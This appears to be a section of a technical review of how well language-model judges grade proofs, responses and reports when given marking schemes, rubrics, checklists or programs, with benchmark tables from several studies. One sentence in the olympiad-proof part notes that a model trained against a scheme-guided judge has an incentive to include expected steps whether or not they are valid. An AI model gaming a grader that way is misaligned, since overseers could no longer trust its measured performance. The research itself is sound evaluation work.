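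### When a marking scheme makes judging worse

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They planted errors in the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad so that each proof should lose a chosen number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs, and the models graded them with no guidance or with both the reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows the average grading error, in points, for eight of the models.

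| Judge | No guidance | Solution and scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 2.15 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.06 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.70 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o | 2.14 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 | 3.07 |

Guidance helped the first three judges and harmed the other five, so it widened the gap between them. Qwen3.5-27B was about as accurate as GPT-5 without guidance, but its error was 0.77 points larger than GPT-5's when both had guidance.

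The judges' explanations show how marking schemes led them to give points to wrong proofs. One proof deserved no points because it set up the wrong graph at the start and every later step depended on it. Without guidance, GPT-5 mini identified this as a fatal flaw and gave 0.75 points on average over 16 attempts. With the marking scheme, it still identified the error but gave partial credit for the later steps and averaged 5.62. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.69 without guidance on another proof that deserved no points. With the scheme, it gave that proof seven points every time.

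Ospanov and colleagues chose these cases because the differences were so large. They attribute the differences to the way a marking scheme breaks one question about the whole proof into several about its parts. A weak judge answers each question by looking for the expected theorem or construction, and does not consider how an early error in the proof affects later parts. Stating how many points a step is worth may also encourage the judge to award most of them.

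This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that a scheme helped every judge, including GPT-4o. How each team obtained its proofs probably explains much of the difference. A flawed proof made by editing the official solution still contains most of the steps and terms in the scheme, so a judge that only matches them will score it too high. A model that fails to solve a problem from scratch often produces nothing that resembles the scheme, so the same judge correctly gives it a low score.

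Ospanov and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off also support this explanation. Guidance raised the model's root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, from 2.52 to 4.00 on proofs with planted errors, but lowered it from 3.16 to 2.29 on Ma and colleagues' proofs. The 27B model, also with its reasoning off, improved on both sets, so the pattern is not universal.

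The distinction matters for training because a model that learns to write proofs for a judge with a marking scheme has an incentive to include the expected steps, whether or not they are valid.

### Arguing for every grade

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method, MABGrader, that makes a judge consider low scores seriously. The model first writes the best case it can for each grade from 0 to 7. It then rates how well individual cases hold up, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the method converts to 0 to 1. After rating each case once, it repeatedly chooses the grade g with the highest value of

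μ_g + c·√(2 ln t / N_g)

and rates that case again. Here μ_g is the average rating so far, N_g is the number of ratings that grade has received, t is the current round and c is 0.25. The second term favours grades with few ratings, so the method spends most of its effort on plausible grades without dropping the others too early. It stops after 16 ratings.

The table shows agreement with the experts as a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76.

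| Judge | Majority of 16 ordinary grades | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With this method, Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the experts more closely than Gemini 3 Pro did with ordinary grading. Repeating the grading could not achieve this, because the judges made the same mistake of grading too generously each time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same grade in all 16 attempts on 38 of the 48 proofs.

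MABGrader calls the judge 24 times for every proof and still needs guidance. The model writes and rates the cases by comparing the proof with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the researchers state that the method does not apply without both. Competitions publish reference solutions, but a new theorem has none. Ospanov and colleagues regard writing a good marking scheme without a solution as an open problem, so a strong model would have to prove a new theorem before it could guide a weaker judge.

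### Marking schemes and more checking

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, compared how much a judge improves when given a marking scheme with how much it improves by putting in more effort. Their judges accept or reject a proof. One test used 429 of Ma and colleagues' proofs and counted those scored 6 or 7 as correct. The other used 204 proofs from three competitions held in 2025, few of them correct. The figures are F1 scores. In the last column, the judge assessed each proof several times and then picked its own best assessment.

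| Judge | Ma's proofs, no scheme | Ma's proofs, scheme | 2025 proofs, no scheme | 2025 proofs, scheme | 2025 proofs, best assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 54.8 | 70.8 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.0 | 79.9 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 68.2 |

On Ma and colleagues' proofs, the marking scheme closed three quarters of the gap between Qwen3-30B and the unguided GPT-OSS-120B. On the 2025 proofs, it closed 8% of the gap, and extra checking helped both judges more. Qwen3-30B accepted nearly every correct 2025 proof, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. The scheme raised that share to 24%.

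A general instruction worked far better there. Telling Qwen3-30B to accept a proof only if it rigorously justifies every step raised F1 from 37.2 to 69.3 without a marking scheme. The same instruction made GPT-OSS-120B too strict on Ma and colleagues' proofs, and it accepted only 26% of the correct ones. The right level of strictness evidently depends on the judge.

Marking schemes also shortened the judges' reasoning. With the scheme, GPT-OSS-120B judged Ma and colleagues' proofs slightly more accurately and wrote about 6,700 tokens per judgement, compared with 12,700 without it. The scheme therefore replaced almost half of this judge's written reasoning.

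More checking also has limits. When a judge had to select the best of several proofs, averaging repeated judgements helped only up to about 32 per proof. Adding a solution or marking scheme did not improve selection, although one of the two selection tests had only 29 problems. When GPT-OSS-120B checked every step separately and rejected a proof if any step failed, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 79% to 36%. The all-or-nothing checklist had a similar effect with security reports.

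Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two very hard problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them, even though a weaker model had written them. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements stopped GPT-5 from accepting wrong proofs. If the set had also included one correct proof that GPT-5 accepted, seven of its eight accepted proofs would still have been wrong.

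## Errors in criteria written by strong models

Most requests to a chatbot have no solution to base a marking scheme on, so whoever writes the criteria has to decide what a good response would contain. Strong models often choose the wrong criteria, and a judge that applies them faithfully will then reach the wrong verdict.

### Expert rubrics and self-written rubrics

In the broadest comparison, *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested seven judges, including the two described earlier, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Each judge was tested with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the task alone, and with an expert's rubric. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge picked the better response.

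| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Rubric quality mattered more than judge quality. With an expert rubric, GPT-4o-mini beat every judge without a rubric. The other six judges differed by up to 18.5 points without a rubric, but by less than three points with the expert one.

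The judges could not write such criteria for themselves. Gemini 3 Pro gained 3.1 points from its own rubric and a further 22.1 from the expert one. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubric, but this only brought it level with the best judges that had no rubric.

Sampling more rubrics or adding rounds of revision did not help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics for each task and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Two rounds of revision lowered its score from 46.7% to 45.7%. It scored 64.5% with just two criteria picked at random from the experts' list.

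In all of these tests, including those that used RocketEval's method of writing checklists, the same model wrote and applied the criteria. The paper comes closest to testing a strong model's rubric on another judge in a small appendix experiment, where two people and a Gemini model judged 100 pairs. With expert rubrics, the people picked correctly 92% of the time and Gemini 83%. With rubrics written by Gemini, the people's accuracy fell to 61% and Gemini's to 54%.

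The people could presumably read the responses just as well in both cases, so the criteria must have caused most of their errors. A weak judge that followed Gemini's criteria would probably do no better than the people did. But the test had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether the people would have judged better without one.

RubricBench probably exaggerates the problem for everyday work, because it includes only difficult pairs. A pair could qualify, for example, if judge models had made at least two errors in reasoning about it. But self-written rubrics can also lower scores on easier material. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% across three general benchmarks with no rubric and 78.5% with its own.

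The same paper repeated part of the RubricBench experiment. Its results for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash were close to the originals, but GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% with no rubric and 51.8% with its own, compared with 40.2% and 46.7% in the original experiment. The two teams used nearly identical prompts for judging without a rubric, so the difference has no obvious explanation. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 33 points from expert rubrics may therefore be unusually large, and its small gain from its own rubrics may not be real.

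### Missing and unnecessary criteria

In one RubricBench task, a user asks for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format and wants it "to handle all the cases". No short program could do this. The expert rubric therefore requires a response to say that covering every case is unrealistic, state which queries its code supports, and implement those.

The model-written rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular software library and code structure, neither of which the user mentioned. One response claimed to handle everything but covered only some queries. The other explained the problem and provided code for a limited set. The judge chose the honest response when using the expert rubric, but chose the one with the false claim when using the model-written rubric.

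Another user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. If the 120,000 is a single deposit with yearly compounding, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%. The expert rubric requires the response to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate.

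A more capable judge would not fix these errors, because following the model's rubric more faithfully would lead it to pick the worse response more reliably.

The problem was worst on safety. With self-written rubrics, judges chose correctly in only 25% to 39% of safety pairs, compared with about 90% or more with expert rubrics. When a user asked for lurid content about a real celebrity, the expert rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric required the details the user had asked for. A rubric can describe a proper refusal, as the earlier safety results showed, but a model that writes criteria from the request alone may turn the request into a list of requirements.

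Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of rubric item by item. Depending on the method, the models recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, while 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing on the experts' list. The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because two criteria matched only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. A sensible point that the experts had left out or phrased more narrowly therefore also counted as a hallucination.

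A separate check suggests the problem is milder. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was and put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the experts' criteria in the lowest category, which is for irrelevant or invented requirements. The models' omissions may therefore be a larger problem than the unnecessary criteria they add.

### How false failures multiply

An unnecessary criterion does limited harm in a pairwise comparison if both responses fail it, but much more harm when a response must meet every criterion to pass, as in the security reports that Asgari and colleagues studied.

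The test uses invented cloud systems for 12 companies. Each system has an inventory of its settings and two planted weaknesses. In one system, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the account that holds the folder keeps no log of who has read them. A correct report names both weaknesses, while flawed reports miss one, invent one, give the wrong location for one or exaggerate the danger.

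Claude Opus 5.5 read the inventories and wrote 12 yes-or-no checks for each system. For the payroll system, its checks included these:

- whether the report recommends closing public access to the payroll files
- whether it says that logging is also off on a second account, and recommends turning it on
- whether it mentions missing safeguards against accidental deletion
- whether it gives a severity and a remedy for every finding

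The correct reports do none of this, because the task was to find weaknesses, not recommend repairs. Opus's checks therefore passed only 4.2% of the correct reports, compared with 95.8% for six checks written by hand. Both lists caught every flawed report. Presenting Opus's checks as a paragraph or scoring each one from 1 to 5 raised the pass rate to at most 8.3%. Changing the judge also made little difference.

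The expert who wrote the checks by hand had an advantage over Opus, because they had planted the weaknesses and knew what a correct report had to contain. Opus saw only the inventory, and its instructions asked for exactly 12 checks of whether a report was correct, without defining "correct". A human security specialist given the same instructions might also have asked for remedies, so the experiment doesn't show that Opus understands security poorly. It shows that a strong model will fill gaps in its instructions with its own standard.

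Even small errors in the checks add up. If check i wrongly fails a correct response with probability fᵢ, and the errors are independent, then

P(a correct response passes) = (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_n)

Ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct responses will together pass only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰). Twenty checks would pass about 36%. A developer who reviewed any one check would find it right 95% of the time and see no reason to remove it. Across 12 versions of the security checklists, this calculation predicted the actual pass rate to within two percentage points.

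A longer list of checks does not necessarily make a judge less accurate. The judge caught 52.1% of flawed reports with two of the hand-written checks, 74.0% with four and 100% with all six, while the pass rate for correct reports stayed at 95.8%. But going from four to eight of Opus's checks lowered the pass rate for correct reports from 20.8% to 2.1%.

Judging without criteria did not solve the problem. When the judges decided only whether a report was correct, they passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that had missed a weakness (100% for Sonnet, 83.3% for Haiku and 75.0% for Opus). The judges needed both an instruction to check for completeness and an accurate definition of it.

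### Criteria based on sample responses

One remedy is to show the model some responses to the task before it writes the criteria. The criteria still count as advance guidance as long as those responses are not the ones being judged. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on JudgeBench and on 10,200 response pairs with human preferences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote criteria and judged responses. The table shows their accuracy as judges, in percent.

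| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human preferences | Llama, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Written with sample responses and refined | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the task alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Ties may explain part of the drop. The judge picks the response with the higher total score, and two responses that both satisfy a list of general criteria get the same score.

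The refinement procedure is meant to produce criteria that distinguish between good responses. The writer sees eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts a first set of criteria. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the writer splits it into narrower ones. The procedure discards a criterion if it repeats another, or if it favours responses from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over those from GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

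Shen and colleagues justify this with an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict. In the simplest case, with m equally good and equally weighted criteria, the limit is

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−m·μ² / (2σ²·[1 + (m − 1)·ρ]))

Here μ is how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better response, σ² is the variance of its random error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. A larger fraction gives a smaller limit, which is better.

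If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), going from 5 criteria to 20 makes the fraction m / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ] four times as large. If ρ is 0.5, the fraction rises only from 1.67 to 1.90, so the 15 extra criteria add almost nothing. The final step of the procedure therefore gives less weight to criteria that overlap. With this step, GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, a difference of about 12 pairs, which could be due to chance. The formula assumes that every criterion favours better responses on average. Criteria that favour worse ones, like those in the SQL case, reduce the average μ.

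Much of the improvement depended on which model wrote the sample responses. The refined criteria reached 62.3% on JudgeBench with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model writing criteria learns more from another model's style of reasoning than from its own. A simpler possibility is that Gemini solved more of the problems and its answers ended up in the criteria. Some of the benefit would then come from giving the judge the answers, as with RocketEval's checklists.

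The procedure may not work as well elsewhere. When *Support Vector Rubrics* reproduced it on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% with ordinary self-written rubrics. The procedure did better on chat and worse on science and code, the opposite of what one would expect if the benefit came from answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* proposes a competing method, so its reproduction is not decisive.

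### Criteria learned from labelled pairs

Their own method, *Support Vector Rubrics*, uses about 36,600 pairs of responses for which the better one is already known. GPT-OSS-120B reads both responses in a pair and proposes criteria that the better one satisfies more fully. These go into a bank that ends up with 1,024 criteria, from which a small neural network selects six for each new task, based only on the words of the task. The judge compares the two responses on each selected criterion, and the method combines the results as

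F(x, a, b) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

where zᵢ says how clearly response a beats response b on criterion i, αᵢ(x) is the criterion's relevance to task x, and wᵢ is its general importance. A positive total favours a. Training adjusts α and w so that F favours the better response. The method then finds pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right, has GPT-OSS-120B write convincing but inferior responses to those tasks, and derives new criteria from them.

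With this bank, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as its 83.1% with expert rubrics. The unchanged bank also raised GPT-4o-mini from 56.1% to 80.3% and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 55.3% to 77.4%, closing 91% and 80% of their respective gaps to GPT-OSS-120B with the same bank. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving a weak judge a stronger model's criteria, although much of the gain came from the labels.

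Most of the benefit came from knowing which criterion to trust. GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.5% with only the top-ranked criterion for each task, but 64.3% with six criteria counted equally. The other five therefore did more harm than good unless the method weighted them correctly. A strong model that writes a plausible list of criteria without labels has no reliable way to set those weights.

The RubricBench result may also overstate how well the method works. The labelled pairs come from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. The researchers removed training examples that shared text with the test, but the remaining ones may still reflect the same raters' habits. Criteria about code or science accounted for only 34 of about 45,700 selections, so even on those subjects the judge relied mainly on general criteria. On the three general benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2%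 with the bank and 87.0% with no rubric.

The bank also has no criterion for whether a response did what the user asked, although the expert rubric has one. As a result, when a user asked for a polished version of a text introducing himself to a graduate school, the judge preferred a neat list of suggestions to the rewritten text.

### Revising criteria without labels

Having a strong model revise a rubric can make it worse. Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to look for ambiguities and gaps in the hand-written security checks and revise them four times. The original checks passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Opus's revisions, they passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Haiku's revisions also lowered the rate to 5.6%, and Sonnet's lowered it to 63.9%. Under Opus, the number of checks that required a remedy rose from one to 13.

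Having the model test its own checks did not help either. It wrote 72 sample reports, stated which should pass, and revised the checks whenever a judge disagreed. The judge agreed on at least 71 of the 72 every time, yet the checks still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had put remedies into all the sample reports it considered good, so the test could not show that remedies were unnecessary.

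A small number of labels helped far more. The researchers showed Opus 36 reports from four of the systems, each marked pass or fail. Opus then revised its criteria once, making remedies optional and adding a check for any other real weakness in the inventory. The pass rate for correct reports rose from 5.6% to more than 80%, and it was 75% on the eight systems that the labelled reports did not cover.

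Further revision without labels then undid some of this improvement. Opus deleted the new check in nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. The checklists had caught every report that omitted a weakness their writer had not anticipated, but after four rounds they caught 25% in one run and 8.3% in another. The same happened when judging whether responses were faithful to their sources. With labels, the share of faithful responses that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, but one round of revision without labels lowered it to 46.4%.

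To find out which checks mattered, Asgari and colleagues divided the credit for each failed report equally among the checks that failed it. The credit counts for a check if the report was flawed and against it if the report was correct. This method gives each check its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors. Across all the revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch at least one flawed report, and only two had ever helped to fail a correct one.

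Restricting the reviser to deleting or merging checks prevented the damage to the security checklists, but only partly prevented damage on a third dataset of summaries. A more elaborate safeguard protects every check that came from a person or from labels, and tests other changes on labelled reports. It kept nine of ten sets of revisions within five points of their starting quality. All the revisers and judges were Claude models, so revisers from a different model family might add something other than remedies.

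### Clearer criteria that no more closely match the experts

Criteria can also fail because judges understand them differently. Han and Kim had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite 23 disputed clauses out of the 75 in three benchmarks' rubrics. They gave it the trial responses that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. With the rewritten clauses, the judges agreed more with one another but not with experts.

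On SummEval's news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.046 to 0.092, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The judges' rank correlation with experts changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

In the control, Opus rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from the rest. Alpha was 0.074 higher than in the control, and the rank correlation with experts was 0.022 lower. The interval for the difference in correlation only just includes zero.

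The other two benchmarks showed no clear effect. On medical conversations from HealthBench, alpha fell by 0.012 and the judges' F1 score against physicians' verdicts fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Opus had rewritten only five of the 34 HealthBench criteria, covering 15% of the cases, so a large change was unlikely. On USR, a set of chatbot dialogues, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful effect, and agreement with human ratings barely changed.

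Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor cannot tell which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts intended. If it picks the wrong reading and states it clearly, the judges will all make the same mistake. Disagreement among the judges still helps identify ambiguous clauses, but someone who knows the intended standard has to decide what those clauses mean. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so they may have been especially likely to interpret its wording the same way.

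### Correct criteria, wrong verdicts

Judges make execution errors even with the right criteria. In the test with 100 RubricBench pairs, people using the expert rubrics were nine percentage points more accurate than Gemini using the same rubrics. The gap roughly measures how much accuracy Gemini lost in applying them.

Some of these errors come from weighing the criteria wrongly. One rubric required a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. One response was a screenplay about a fictional player. The other named a real quarterback but placed him in college football and was not a screenplay. The judge noted that neither met the NFL requirement, then counted the criteria each had satisfied and wrongly chose the screenplay. In a case about drinking water, both responses satisfied every criterion, so the judge made up another one to choose between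 them. The rubric partly caused this second error because it gave the judge no way to choose.

Other errors come from criteria that the judge can't check. *Support Vector Rubrics* examined 42 pairs that GPT-OSS-120B got wrong with both the learned criteria and the expert ones. In 19 of them, the judge had a suitable criterion but could not apply it reliably. In one case, the criterion required the response to begin with a verb, and another case involved a multi-step chemistry calculation. Most of the remaining pairs were matters of taste, and five probably had wrong labels.

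A judge can reason correctly and then report the opposite verdict. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it with a response made up entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the response asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Writers can avoid this error by phrasing every check so that "yes" means the response is good, as Asgari and colleagues instructed their models to do.

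## How capable a judge must be to use guidance

Fairly capable judges made the execution errors while using expert rubrics, so a developer who wants a cheaper judge needs to know how small a model can be before such errors become too common. That depends largely on how much the guidance leaves for the judge to decide. A judge with an answer key may only have to recognize that "2.00" and "2" are the same number, but if the criterion is economy in an essay, it has to decide which sentences are unnecessary.

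### Comparing a response with a key

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with 210 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest judge in RocketEval. Their judge is an encoder, a model that reads text but does not write any. It takes the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs the probability that the response is correct.

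To make training data, the researchers had 36 models answer questions from standard benchmarks. A larger model, Nemotron-Super, compared each response with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. The researchers trained the encoder on about a million of these labels. Eleven people labelled a sample of the responses and agreed with Nemotron-Super 97.5% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge gave the same verdict as Nemotron-Super. Every judge had the reference answer. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and SQuAD-v2 is a set of questions about passages. The encoder's training data did not include GPQA.

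| Judge | MMLU | GPQA | MATH | SQuAD-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching program | 88.1 | 68.0 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 50.2 | 65.9 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained | 94.3 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 84.9 |
| Encoder (0.2B), trained | 98.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 98.6 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 81.1 |

On MMLU, the prompted 0.6B judge performed at chance even when given the correct answer. This fits the earlier result in which a 0.6B judge gained nothing from reference answers on mathematics and code. Yet training on the same kind of data as the encoder raised the 0.6B model to 94.3%. A very small model can therefore compare a response with an answer key, but it can't reliably learn what to do from a prompt. This may also be why Llama-3.2-1B gained almost nothing from GPT-4o's checklists.

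The encoder's eight-point lead over the 14B judge on SQuAD-v2 probably overstates the encoder's ability, because Nemotron-Super supplied both its training labels and the test labels. Where a passage allows several acceptable answers, the encoder could learn which ones Nemotron-Super tends to accept, but the 14B judge had no chance to.

Another test shows that a judge with an answer key has little reasoning left to do. The researchers trained an encoder that saw the reference answer and the response but never the question. It scored 97.3% on multiple-choice tests, against 97.7% for the ordinary encoder, and both scored 93.9% on mathematics. It did clearly worse only on questions about passages, where accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. The prompted judges also did not become more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning first.

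A judge must still find the final answer in a response before comparing it with the key. The text-matching program looked for the words "Final answer" and compared whatever followed with the key. More than 60% of Llama 3 70B's responses to mathematics problems did not follow the expected format, so the program often failed to find their answers.

### Programs that replace the judge

A strong model can also write its guidance as a program, which a computer can run without an AI judge. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) tried this on the task of judging how relevant a document is to a search query. They compared the programs' verdicts with grades from trained assessors at NIST, the American standards institute.

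Claude Opus 5.5 reads the query, the official grading guidelines, a few graded examples from other queries and five ungraded passages for this one. It then writes a program, typically about 70 lines long, that answers four questions about each passage. Is the passage on the subject? Does it contain some answer? Does it contain the exact answer? Is it mainly about the query? A fixed rule turns the replies into a grade:

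- 0 if the passage is not on the subject
- 1 if it is on the subject but has no answer
- 3 if it has the exact answer and is mainly about the query
- 2 in all other cases

Opus writes three programs independently for each query, and each passage receives their average grade, rounded down.

One query asks when the Salvation Army was founded. One of Opus's three programs for it searches for the organisation's name and for sentences about its founding that contain 1865 or 1878. Opus has in effect written an answer key with instructions for finding the answer. All three programs give a 3 to a passage that says William Booth founded the organisation in 1865. Another passage says only that the name came into use in 1878. The programs give it 1, 0 and 1, and the average is rounded down to 0, which matches the assessor's grade.

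The table shows agreement with the assessors as Krippendorff's alpha. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same passages in lists of up to 100. In the last two columns, Opus or Sonnet also saw 16 passages that the assessors had graded for the same query.

| Test set | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet 5.5, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages, 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
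| Short passages, 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Short passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Short passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Short passages, 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04, long documents | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TREC-COVID, long documents | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Without labels, the programs roughly matched Sonnet on most of the short passages but did worse than it on long documents. They beat Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker judge that read each passage with the same guidelines, by 0.11 in 2019 and 0.07 in 2021. Code written by a strong model can therefore judge better than a weaker model that can interpret the passages but has no guidance for the particular query.

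The early results somewhat overstate how well the programs perform, because Agichtein and colleagues developed the method on the 2019 and 2020 sets and changed it after a trial on the 2021 set. They also compared the programs with Sonnet judging one passage at a time on three held-out sets. Without labels, the programs were significantly worse than Sonnet on all three. With 16 labels, they were better on the 2022 passages and not significantly different on the long documents.

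The labels show where the assessors separated one grade from the next, which the guidelines don't specify. On the first three sets, 16 labels raised the programs' alpha by 0.10 to 0.17. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, but choosing those four passages requires already knowing their grades. Anyone could instead label the three passages that best match the query's keywords, but this raised alpha by at most 0.03.

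Some of the programs' failures show what a judge that can read would add. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage compares the uninsulated parts of a wall to a bridge that heat and cold travel across. An assessor and Sonnet both gave it a 2. The programs searched for phrases such as "thermal bridge", found none and gave it a 0. The programs written with labels made the same mistake.

Replacing the judge with programs also makes the results depend entirely on the model that writes them. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote the programs instead of Opus, alpha on the 2021 set fell from 0.65 to 0.34. A single program for all queries scored no higher than 0.12 on any of the first three sets. The Opus programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query, so they are cheaper than Sonnet only when a query has at least about 200 to 350 documents to judge.

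### Checking explicit requirements

Many requests have no correct answer to check against, but they do set requirements, such as a word limit, a format or a tone. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges check such requirements, using 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. People corrected the checklist of requirements for each instruction and decided which ones each response met. The judges received the checklists and had to answer yes or no for each item.

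The table gives F1 scores for recognising met requirements and for recognising violations. The last column is the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of the responses to an instruction and the correct ordering.

| Judge | Met | Violated | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
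| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The judges differ most clearly in recognising violations, where Qwen3-8B scored less than half as much as Gemini 3 Pro with the same checklists. The small judges scored nearly as well as the large ones at recognising met requirements, but this is weak evidence of their ability. The responses met about three quarters of the requirements, so a judge that always said yes would score roughly 0.85 in the first column, the same as both Qwen3 judges.

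Checklists raised Qwen3-32B's rank correlation from 0.13, when it compared pairs of responses without one, to 0.29, when it checked each item. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Qwen's gain was 41% of the gap between its score without a checklist and Flash's score without one, and 35% of the gap to Flash's score with one. Some of this gain may come from switching from pairwise comparison to separate yes-or-no questions.

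Reasoning still helped when the judge had an explicit checklist. With reasoning switched off, the rank correlation of GLM-4.6, one of the better open models, fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Qwen3-32B's fell only from 0.29 to 0.25, perhaps because it was already low.

Judges did best on requirements about numbers and format. They fell furthest behind people on style and on whether a response suited a described situation. A yes-or-no question about tone requires more judgment than one about length, because the judge has to decide what the right tone would be.

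Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, varied how specific the criteria were while keeping the judges the same. The test was whether Qwen models of several sizes preferred a physician's answer to a health question over a poor one. They judged with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 criteria shared by many questions, or with criteria physicians had written for that question. The judges chose the physician's answer most often with the question-specific criteria. With broad criteria, they often marked both answers satisfactory, which produced ties.

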